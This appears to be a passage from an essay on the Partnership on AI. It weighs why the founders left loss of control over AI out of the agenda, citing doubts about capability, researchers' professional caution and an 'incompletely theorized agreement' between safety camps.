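The Partnership's agenda included jobs despite the uncertainty, and by 2023 it included bioweapons despite the scale of the harm. Loss of control differs from these most clearly in the AI capabilities it requires, and founders who explained their doubts about it, such as LeCun, usually cited that difference. A sincere judgment about the technology is therefore a more plausible reason for the omission than a general dislike of frightening subjects. This explanation is less convincing for 2023, when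 the Partnership was willing to define a class of models by abilities beyond those of current AI.

Baum suggests that researchers might also avoid the subject because many of them prefer systems they can build and test, and fear that talk of superintelligence will damage their reputations. He cites a similar division in nanotechnology, where most researchers wanted attention and money to go to present work rather than to more radical possibilities. The founders' representatives were largely researchers, so professional caution could have shaped the tenets without any instruction from their employers. This explanation fits Horvitz badly, since he had organised a panel on the subject and written about it under his own name.

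*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on AI policy, proposes that the two camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people settle on a rule or decision without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. The Partnership's safety pillar works much like this. Bostrom's institute, which feared extinction, and a maker of medical software, which feared lawsuits, could both want AI aligned with people's ethics and preferences.

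Such agreements are easiest to keep while they remain general. Everyone in the Partnership could support fairness, but Access Now and Amazon could not both get what they wanted on selling facial recognition to the police. The sentence about alignment has not been tested as publicly. It would be if a partner asked the companies to delay or abandon a profitable system because people might lose control of it.
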